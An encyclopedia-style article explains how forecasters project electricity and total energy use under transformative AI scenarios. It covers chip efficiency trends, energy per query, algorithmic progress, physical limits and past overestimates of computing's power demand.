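# Projections of total energy use under transformative AI scenarios

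## What is being projected, and the arithmetic behind it

Projections of total energy use under transformative AI scenarios estimate how much electricity and total energy the world would use if artificial intelligence transformed the economy. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on AI's effects, so it can cover different kinds of technology. Software that took over most office work might meet it, and so might robots that built factories, though the robots would probably need far more steel and energy.

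Forecasters usually start by estimating how much energy AI itself will use. They combine two trends that have lasted for decades, the fall in electricity needed per calculation and the enormous growth in the number of calculations. Estimating the whole world's energy use takes further steps, which are based on weaker evidence.

### Training, inference, tokens and operations

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers little by little until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Training uses energy mostly once for each model, while inference uses energy every time the model runs.

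Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and companies count and price use by the token. Beneath the tokens is arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token. (Chip makers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed.)

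### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second. People describe the size of a data centre in megawatts or gigawatts (GW), which are units of power, and its yearly consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh), which are units of energy. World totals usually come in exajoules (EJ), where one exajoule is a billion billion joules. Three conversions cover nearly everything:

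- 1 GW running all year, for 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh.
- 1 EJ is about 278 TWh.
- 1 terawatt (TW, a thousand gigawatts) running all year uses about 31.5 EJ.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, compiles many of the statistics that projections start from. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households. The arithmetic supports this comparison, since 100 megawatts for a year is 876 gigawatt-hours, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours per household, which is a constant draw of one kilowatt each.

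Capacity and average output can both be measured in gigawatts, but for some sources average output is far below capacity. Figures in the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) put the world's solar capacity at about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025. Solar panels generated nearly 2,700 TWh that year, roughly a ninth of what 2,800 GW would produce at full capacity all year, partly because many of the panels were installed during the year. Nuclear plants, with only 420 GW of capacity, generated 2,858 TWh, over three-quarters of their maximum. A data centre running day and night on solar power therefore needs several gigawatts of panels, plus storage, for each gigawatt it draws.

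### Electricity, final energy and primary energy

Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, such as coal at the mine or crude oil at the well. Final energy is what reaches the user after conversion and transport, such as petrol in the tank or electricity at the socket. Electricity made up 21% of final energy in 2025, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. A forecast that AI will double the world's electricity use is therefore a much smaller claim than one that it will double total energy use.

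More energy is lost after delivery. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new* (Evans and Nam, 2026) cites a chart of world transport in which about 20 of every 105 units of energy used end up moving people or goods. Across the whole energy system, about two-thirds of primary energy becomes waste heat.

Primary energy totals also depend on an accounting convention. For coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel, statisticians count the energy that enters the power station, but for wind and solar they count the electricity that comes out. A data centre that switches from coal power to solar power therefore cuts its recorded primary energy use by more than half without doing any less computing. Evans and Nam explain that the Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes long-running world energy statistics, corrected for this until 2024 by counting wind and solar as the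 amount of fossil fuel that would have generated the same electricity. Anyone making long-range projections of primary energy needs to state which convention they follow, because a mostly solar world would have a much lower total under the present one.

### The scale today

The IEA's *Global Energy Review* puts world primary energy in 2025 at 655 EJ, an average of 20.8 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives just over 600 EJ, or about 19 TW. The two nearly agree on fossil fuels, at around 520 EJ, so the difference is in non-fossil energy, probably in how they count firewood and other biomass. Twenty terawatts is a reasonable round figure.

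The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) estimates that the world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW. Generation was about 12% higher, at 32,132 TWh, because power stations use some of their own output and grids lose some on the way. Quoted figures for AI's share of "world electricity" may use either total.

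Data centres' electricity use is harder to estimate. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of world electricity consumption (the agency's overview page gives 1.5%). Evans and Nam report an Energy Institute figure of 788 TWh for the same year. Such estimates depend on what the analyst counts as a data centre and how hard they assume the servers run. The IEA has called for more systematic disclosure from technology companies.

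AI's share is even less certain. The trade publication Enlit World reports an IEA projection that AI-focused data centres will triple their consumption to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. Some AI work also runs in ordinary data centres, so these figures only approximate AI's own use. The two estimates for all data centres differ by 300 TWh, about twice the implied 2025 consumption of AI-focused centres.

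| 2025 | TWh a year | EJ a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, implied by the projection in Enlit World | about 155 | 0.6 | 18 GW |
| All data centres, IEA | 485 | 1.7 | 55 GW |
| All data centres, Energy Institute figure in Evans and Nam | 788 | 2.8 | 90 GW |
| World electricity consumption, IEA | 28,600 | 103 | 3.3 TW |
| World primary energy, Energy Institute | over 167,000 | over 600 | 19 TW |
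| World primary energy, IEA | 182,000 | 655 | 20.8 TW |

AI accounts for a very small share of total energy use, but its share is growing fast. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA. World electricity demand rose 3% and primary energy demand 1.3%.

### The basic identity

One multiplication underlies nearly every estimate of AI's electricity use:

*electricity for AI = operations performed × energy per operation × overhead*

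The overhead covers cooling, power conversion losses and whatever else the building needs. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness, the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A value of 1.2 means the site uses 20% more energy than its computing equipment alone.

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and the chips and their servers use a trillionth of a joule for each. The computing then takes 10¹⁴ joules, or about 28 gigawatt-hours. An overhead of 1.2 raises that to 33 gigawatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt data centre would use in two weeks. The energy per operation has to be the figure the machines achieve in practice, because chips draw power even while waiting for data, and a figure derived from the maker's top speed is therefore too low.

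Some forecasters multiply the number of tasks by the energy per task instead. Energy per task can fall much faster than energy per operation, because better software does the same job with fewer operations. The IEA reports that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Total consumption still rose, because more people used AI and they used it for heavier work. Generating a video, or having a model reason at length or act as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. Either form of the identity works, but a forecaster who combines growth in operations from one source with the fall in energy per task from another counts the software savings twice, since the number of operations already reflects them.

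For growth over time, the identity becomes a division. If computation grows threefold a year while efficiency, the number of operations per joule, grows 1.4-fold, and the overhead stays put, electricity use grows by 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1-fold a year. It doubles every eleven months. This is what happens if those rates persist from a starting point of 155 TWh:

| After | Computation | Energy per operation | Electricity | TWh a year |
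|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | ×3 | ×0.71 | ×2.1 | 330 |
| 3 years | ×27 | ×0.36 | ×9.8 | 1,500 |
| 5 years | ×243 | ×0.19 | ×45 | 7,000 |
| 7 years | ×2,187 | ×0.095 | ×207 | 32,000 |
| 10 years | ×59,049 | ×0.035 | ×2,042 | 316,000 |

In the seventh year, AI would use more electricity than the world consumed in 2025, and in the tenth it would use more energy than the world's total primary energy supply. AI's electricity use would grow sixfold in less than two and a half years, whereas world energy demand took 75 years to grow that much, according to the Energy Institute.

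The table is not a forecast, because limits on money, chips, power stations or the usefulness of more computing would slow growth long before the tenth year. The 50% rise in 2025 was already well below the table's 2.1-fold annual growth. The result is also very sensitive to the difference between growth in computation and growth in efficiency. If efficiency doubled each year while computation still tripled, electricity use would grow 1.5-fold a year. After ten years it would be 58 times the starting level, compared with about 2,000 times in the first case.

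### Three layers of a total

The identity covers only electricity for computing. A total for the world needs two more layers.

One layer is the energy that goes into making chips, servers, buildings and the power stations that feed them. This layer matters most when growth is fast, because in a fleet of machines that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old, and making them took energy before they did any work. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, by the IEA's count. World output was roughly $115 trillion, and an average dollar of it took about 5.7 megajoules of primary energy. At that rate, a crude estimate of the energy behind the year's spending is a little over 2 EJ, more than the 1.7 EJ of electricity that data centres consumed. The true figure is probably much lower, since much of the price of an AI chip pays for design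 and profit, but the layer is still too large to ignore.

The last layer is the energy used by the rest of the economy as AI changes it. If AI makes people richer, they may heat and cool larger homes, travel more and buy more goods. AI may also save energy by running factories and power grids better. The IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. Applied to today's total, that would be about 7 to 26 EJ, and the low end is nearly four times the electricity that all data centres now use. The agency based this estimate on task-by-task productivity gains, which assume a much milder change than a second industrial revolution. It also estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 EJ by 2035 if companies adopt them widely.

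Adding the layers together can count the same energy twice, because a chip factory's electricity is already in the figures for industry, and a model of the whole economy may already include the data centres. Two projections of "AI's energy use" can differ a hundredfold simply because one covers only the first layer and the other includes the third.

### Reference classes and demand feedback

A reference-class forecast uses the outcomes of similar past cases as its starting estimate, so its accuracy depends on how closely those cases resemble the new one. Someone forecasting AI's electricity use might look at how energy use changed during earlier expansions of computing, or after the arrival of steam power, and then adjust for how AI differs.

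Demand feedback is the effect of AI on demand for its own services and for energy. It works through prices, incomes, new uses and new building capacity. For instance, cheaper AI attracts more use, and robots that build power stations would ease the electricity shortage that had been limiting AI. The number of operations in the identity therefore depends partly on the energy each one takes, and a forecaster who extends the two trends separately omits the link between them.

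## Energy per unit of computation, from early computers to AI chips

AI chips have recently become roughly 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year. Computers improved faster than that for half a century and then slowed down. Forecasters have to choose which period's trend to extend, and that choice greatly affects projections over ten or twenty years.

### Koomey's law

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Their data run from ENIAC, an electronic computer announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. For each machine, they divided the number of calculations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of the speeds came from the economist William Nordhaus's history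 of computing, and the power figures came from measurements at full load.

Efficiency kept doubling at a similar pace across very different machines. In the vacuum tube era, from 1946 to 1958, it doubled every 1.35 years. It rose faster still as transistors replaced tubes, then more slowly while engineers built computers from separate transistors. From 1975, the efficiency of PCs doubled every 1.52 years. But individual machines differed widely from the trend. Around 1960 the best computers were about a hundred times as efficient as the worst, and in the 2000s they were still two or three times as efficient. A few years of figures for one kind of computer are therefore a poor guide to the trend.

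In a 2016 article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reported that progress had slowed, with efficiency doubling every 2.6 years since about 2000 by the same full-load measure. Doubling every 1.57 years makes computers 83 times as efficient in a decade, while doubling every 2.6 years makes them only 14 times as efficient. Over two decades, the gains are about 6,800-fold and 200-fold. The article gives 100-fold and 16-fold for one decade because it rounds the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years.

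Supercomputer efficiency has followed a similar trend. In *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that the best efficiency among high-performance computers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. According to the University of Granada, they drew on 9,682 entries in thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the most powerful machines. Speed doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so the machines' power demand must have grown by about 7% a year.

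Koomey and Naffziger also found that computers' efficiency was improving faster in typical use than at full load. Most computers run at full speed only 1% or 2% of the time, so their electricity use depends heavily on what they draw while idle, and engineers had become very good at cutting idle power. For servers tested between 2009 and 2016, efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years, while efficiency in typical office use, at about a tenth of full load, doubled every 1.7 years. AI benefits much less from this because companies try to keep expensive AI chips busy around the clock. They note that the efficiency of the busier servers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon was growing at about the full-load rate. The slower, full-load trend is therefore the better starting point for AI.

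### Why the pace slowed

A transistor is an electrical switch. Each time it switches, it charges or discharges a tiny store of electricity, which takes energy proportional to the size of the store (the capacitance) times the square of the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described the effects of shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in proportion. If its dimensions and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage to 0.49, and the energy per switch to 0.34. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast, so a chip of the same size does 2.9 times as much work without giving off more heat.

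This is Dennard scaling, and it made efficiency almost a by-product of cheaper chips. Koomey and colleagues explain that manufacturers wanted smaller transistors mainly because each one cost less. Manufacturers also had to cut the power per transistor to keep the heat manageable.

In the early 2000s, the supply voltage largely stopped falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. At supply voltages below about one volt, leakage could cancel the energy savings. If a transistor shrinks to 0.7 times its size at the same voltage, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 times its previous value. That is a 1.4-fold gain, compared with 2.9-fold under Dennard scaling.

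With a new generation of chips every two years, full Dennard scaling would double efficiency every 1.3 years, and shrinking at constant voltage would double it every 3.9 years. The actual doubling times, 1.57 and 2.6 years, lie between these values. After 2000, designers evidently found some savings besides those from shrinking transistors, such as by putting several moderately fast processors on a chip instead of one very fast one. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, attribute the slowdown partly to the end of Dennard scaling and partly to the difficulty of improving something engineers had already worked on for decades.

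Heat has also become a serious problem. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold rise by 2027.

### AI chips and AI supercomputers

Chip efficiency is usually measured in operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the leading chips had doubled their efficiency about every two years. It gives up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and up to 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA, both with 16-bit numbers. An operation on the H100 therefore takes at least 0.7 trillionths of a joule. Epoch AI's running overview, *AI energy use*, still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year in 2026.

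Other samples show slower improvement. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, found that the energy efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning doubled every 3.0 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of complete installations improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. That figure includes the power demand of the whole data centre and covers the most powerful systems of their time, which were not always the most efficient.

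| Machines | Years | Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, Koomey and colleagues | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 1.56× | 83× |
| All computers, revised trend in Electronic Design | from about 2000 | 2.6 years | 1.31× | 14× |
| High-performance computers, Prieto and colleagues | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 1.35× | 21× |
| Machine-learning GPUs, Longterm Wiki copy | – | 3.0 years | 1.26× | 10× |
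| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI | to 2024 | about 2 years | 1.4× | about 30× |
| AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2019–2025 | 2.4 years | 1.34× | 19× |

The more recent rows agree fairly well despite the different machines, and the slowdown that began around 2000 also applies to AI chips. An efficiency gain of 1.3 to 1.4-fold a year seems a sensible default. The supercomputer figure is probably the best single choice for forecasting electricity use because it includes the rest of the building. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, and the rest goes to things like networking, cooling and other server parts. Halving the energy used by GPUs would therefore cut a site's total by about a fifth if nothing else changed.

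All the AI figures here are also peak figures, calculated by dividing the maker's stated top speed by the chip's maximum power. Actual efficiency can improve faster or slower than peak efficiency, depending on how well programmers keep the chips supplied with data.

### Lower numerical precision

Trends like these hold the number format fixed, so they leave out the large energy savings from using shorter numbers. AI models still work well with rounded numbers, so developers have moved from 32 binary digits (bits) per number to 16, and now often use 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, and fewer bits move between memory and processor. Switching an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles its peak speed within the same power limit, which raises its best efficiency from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion operations per joule.

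Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed at 16 bits grew 36% a year. Beyond this trend, further gains came from number formats designed for AI and from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

The energy saving from shorter number formats cannot continue for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. If each halving doubles the operations per joule, the first three give an eightfold gain, equal to about six years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Forecasters who include this effect should treat it as a one-off gain and count operations and efficiency in the same format. Dividing growth in 8-bit operations by the improvement in 16-bit efficiency will overestimate electricity use.

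### Energy per operation, per token and per task

Energy per operation depends on the hardware. Energy per token also depends on the model's size and on how busy the software keeps the chips. Energy per task depends on all of these and on how many tokens the model needs to finish the task. People often quote one of these figures as if it were another.

A model with 200 billion parameters, all of them in use, needs about 400 billion operations per token, which would take an H100 0.3 joules at its peak 16-bit rate. Real systems use much more. In *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a Microsoft study, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimated the energy per query from the number of tokens that an H100 server can produce under realistic conditions. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.34 watt-hours (about 1,200 joules), with half of the estimates between 0.18 and 0.67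 watt-hours. For a 500-token reply, the median works out to 2.4 joules per token, eight times the figure at the chip's peak rate. Much of the difference arises because the chip spends time waiting for the model's parameters, which it must fetch from memory repeatedly as it generates the reply. The rest of the server and the cooling also use power.

Even so, 0.34 watt-hours is lower than many public estimates. Oviedo and colleagues found that tests can overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 when their setup differs from that of a large commercial service. Commercial services process many users' queries together, so each reading of the model's parameters serves all of them.

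In the same study, median energy per query rose 13-fold, to 4.32 watt-hours, when queries used 15 times as many tokens, as happens when a model reasons at length before answering. Energy per token fell by about 15%. Agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can use even more energy per request. Our World in Data's *how much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* quotes IEA estimates of around 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an agent and around 50 watt-hours for one with reasoning. Those estimates cover only the electricity used by the GPUs.

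Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a service answering a billion queries a day would use 0.8 gigawatt-hours daily. A billion median queries would use only 0.34 gigawatt-hours, so heavy queries presumably pull up the average. If a tenth of the queries became long ones, daily use would rise to 1.8 gigawatt-hours. They thought better models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, and that a targeted set of improvements would bring daily use back to 0.9 gigawatt-hours. At 0.8 gigawatt-hours a day, the service would use 0.3 TWh a year, about 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

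### How much of the saving comes from software

The IEA reports that energy use per task is falling at least tenfold a year. Chips' energy efficiency improves only 1.4-fold a year, so software and the way companies run it would have to account for the remaining factor of at least seven.

Direct studies of software progress give smaller numbers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year,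 and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

Multiplying 2.8 by 1.4 gives about fourfold a year, well short of tenfold. Also, Ho and colleagues measured savings in training, which do not carry over fully to inference. When a developer balances model size against the amount of training text, model size grows roughly with the square root of the training computation. Cutting that computation 2.8-fold would then shrink the model, and hence the operations per token, by only 1.7-fold.

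The remainder probably comes from choices that these studies do not capture. Developers train small models for longer than the balanced recipe suggests, or train them to imitate large ones, because small models are cheaper to run. They also use lower precision and serve more queries at once. Prices have fallen at least as fast as the IEA's energy figure. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to energy, but the wide range is a reason for caution because a yearly rate for "energy per task" depends heavily on which task the analyst picks.

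Hardware also affects the energy per token in ways that operations per joule do not capture. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Newer machines evidently do more agent work for each operation in their specifications, enough to raise the average across the installed stock nearly 1.8-fold. If power demand follows the specifications, the energy per unit of agent work is falling considerably faster than the energy per operation.

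### OpenAI's training losses

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave evidence of faster progress in training by reporting the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token, so a lower loss is better. A perplexity of four is like choosing among four equally likely options.

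*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, with Tom Cunningham), from the evaluation group METR, examined the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same unseen text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

OpenAI clearly became much better at pretraining in 2026. However, METR's chart is of little use for forecasting energy, because it plots loss against release date, and a developer can lower the loss with better methods, better data or more computation. Better methods reduce the energy needed to reach a given loss, while more computation increases the energy used. Separating these effects would require knowing how many operations were used to train each model.

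One fairly ordinary explanation is that research and computing capacity both contributed to the steep line. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It then applied two years of research at once and, on this account, used the computing capacity it had accumulated. If so, the line partly reflects bigger training runs, and extending it as a trend in efficiency would be a mistake.

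Loss and energy per task can also change almost independently. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. Energy per task fell rapidly over much of that period. But later training can also teach a model to reason for longer, which raises energy per task without changing the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

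The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small set of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

### Physical limits

Computers of the present kind cannot keep getting more efficient forever. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary chips erase information constantly. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 outputs 0 for the other three combinations, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which inputs produced it.

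Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, turned the Landauer limit into a limit on AI arithmetic. An operation on two 8-bit numbers returns one 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits, and they allowed a little extra for intermediate steps, making 10. That gives at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They took current chips to manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. (The H100's 16-bit figure is about a seventh of that, so for such chips the gap is wider.)

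Conventional silicon chips will probably stop improving far short of Landauer's limit. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated the minimum energy such chips could use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, including losses from leakage. They concluded that energy efficiency could still improve about 200-fold, and Davidson and colleagues use that figure for the present type of chip.

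If energy efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, the remaining 200-fold gain would take about 20 years (ln 200 ÷ ln 1.3 = 5.30 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 20).

| Room for improvement | At 1.3× a year | At 1.4× a year | At 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold (conventional chips) | 20 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 3,000,000-fold (Landauer limit) | 57 years | 44 years | 22 years |

Three of the years in the top row have already passed, since the 200-fold estimate dates from 2023. If computation triples every year, it grows 200-fold in less than five years. Once chips stop improving, electricity use per operation stays constant and total use rises as fast as computation.

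Some researchers think the useful gains will end sooner. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that hardware improvements large enough to offset exponential growth are no longer realistic, and that heavier use will absorb most of any further savings. Their argument is strong for buildings. The best data centres use only about 1.1 times as much electricity as their computing equipment, and this ratio cannot fall below 1, so cutting overhead further could save at most 9% of their electricity. Bashir and colleagues make a similar point about the move from small computer rooms to large cloud centres, which saved a great deal of energy but can happen only once. The argument is weaker for chips. Progress has slowed since 2000, but the AI record to 2025 shows no sign of a halt, and a 200-fold margin would allow more than a decade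 of improvement at the present rate.

Reversible computing might get past Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, so it need not erase anything. Bashir and colleagues describe the field as largely theoretical and far from practical use. Koomey and colleagues mention optical and quantum computing as other possible routes. None of these approaches has a record of yearly improvement for AI work that forecasters could extrapolate.

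Transformative AI could also change the rate of improvement. Human engineers achieved all the historical gains, but Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. If AI doubled efficiency every year, conventional chips would reach their limit in eight years (right-hand column of the table). The historical rate would then be too pessimistic at first and far too optimistic soon afterwards.

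The limits of software are much harder to estimate. In a note they call rough, Davidson and colleagues suggest room for about a ten-trillion-fold improvement. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning and assume that a model called GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ to train, a gap of 100,000-fold. They add a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹² for better data and methods than the brain's. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run on an older list of its key findings, at only about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Starting from that figure would shrink the first gap to 500-fold and the whole estimate by a factor of 200, to tens of billions-fold. Nearly all of the remaining improvement rests on the guess about how far a machine could outperform the brain.

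## Earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use and how they turned out

Analysts have forecast computing's electricity use for more than 25 years, mostly by multiplying growth in demand for computing by an allowance for efficiency. The best-known forecasts were far too high, so many people now expect any alarming new one to be too high as well. But electricity use by US data centres has since grown much faster than analysts predicted in a careful 2016 forecast.

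### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They estimated that all computers and chips, including the power needed to make them, used about 13%. They thought half the grid could be powering the digital economy within ten years. The article opens *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection of the e-mails and letters that followed.

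Huber and Mills multiplied the number of devices by the power each one used. They assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts and that the average user was online for 12 hours a week, which they converted to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Those assumptions actually give 624 kilowatt-hours, though they thought office use was heavier. Including servers, routers and other equipment, they estimated the internet's total use at 290 TWh. They knew chips were becoming more efficient but argued that demand was growing faster.

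Huber and Mills greatly overestimated the power a PC uses. Specialists from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the electronics industry replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, and that Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business PCs as there were. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000), Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley reported that better inputs cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use about eightfold, which would make it roughly 36 TWh. All office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of US electricity.

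Koomey also checked the claim against national statistics. Growth in US electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year as the internet spread. If Mills had been right, it should have sped up.

Mills had one reasonable point. A government survey had put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national electricity supply in 1995, so a total of several per cent was not absurd. But the survey did not justify his figure of 1,000 watts per PC, and his ten-year forecast was far too high. According to a slide from NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. That excludes home and office computers, but they used nowhere near the further 48% needed to match the forecast.

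### Traffic multiplied by efficiency

In 2007 the EPA told Congress that data centres' electricity use would double in about five years if the trend continued. According to Bashir and colleagues, later studies found growth of only 24% from 2005 to 2010 and 4% from 2010 to 2014. The trend came from an unusual period; data centres' consumption had doubled worldwide between 2000 and 2005, according to *Feeding the Machine* by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues. The 2008 recession probably also slowed growth.

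The most quoted forecast of the next decade came from Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. They worked at the telecommunications company Huawei and estimated data centres' electricity from internet traffic:

*next year's electricity = this year's electricity × growth in traffic × (1 − annual saving)*

In their expected case, data centres used 196 TWh in 2010 and traffic grew 76-fold by 2030. Electricity per unit of traffic fell 10% a year until 2021 and then 5% a year, because they expected progress in chips to slow. Over twenty years the savings multiply to 0.9¹¹ × 0.95⁹, or 0.198, and 196 × 76.4 × 0.198 is about 2,965 TWh. That matches the 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of world electricity, in IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. The same calculation gives approximate totals for the other two cases:

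| Case | Growth in traffic, 2010–2030 | Annual saving until 2021 | Data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 57-fold | 15% | 1,100 TWh |
| Expected | 76-fold | 10% | 2,967 TWh |
| Worst | 111-fold | 5% | 7,900 TWh |

In the worst case, which became famous, communication technology would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030, compared with 8% in the best case. Both figures include phones, televisions, networks and the manufacture of all the equipment. Small differences in the assumed yearly rates of change account for much of the range. Wireless networks, for example, use 34 TWh in the best case and 2,800 TWh in the worst, about 80 times as much, although traffic differs less than fourfold.

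Andrae and Edler expected the outcome to fall between the best and expected cases. They thought costs would probably prevent the worst case, whose data-centre figure they called "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic".

It is too early to judge a forecast for 2030, but the expected case for data centres looks much too high because consumption would have to grow sixfold in five years from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025. The best case looks quite plausible. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports an industry think tank's estimate of growth in 2025. Five more years at that rate would take the IEA figure to about 1,060 TWh, almost exactly the best case.

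### Computing against the world's energy

The chip industry made an even bolder comparison, between computing's energy use and all the energy the world produces. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a research consortium, released a ten-year research plan in January 2021. Their *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) describes computing's energy use as doubling about every three years while world energy production grows about 2% a year. Their slides on the full plan, *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), warn that computing would need more energy than the world produces by 2040. An earlier industry roadmap had made much the same claim, according to Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040*.

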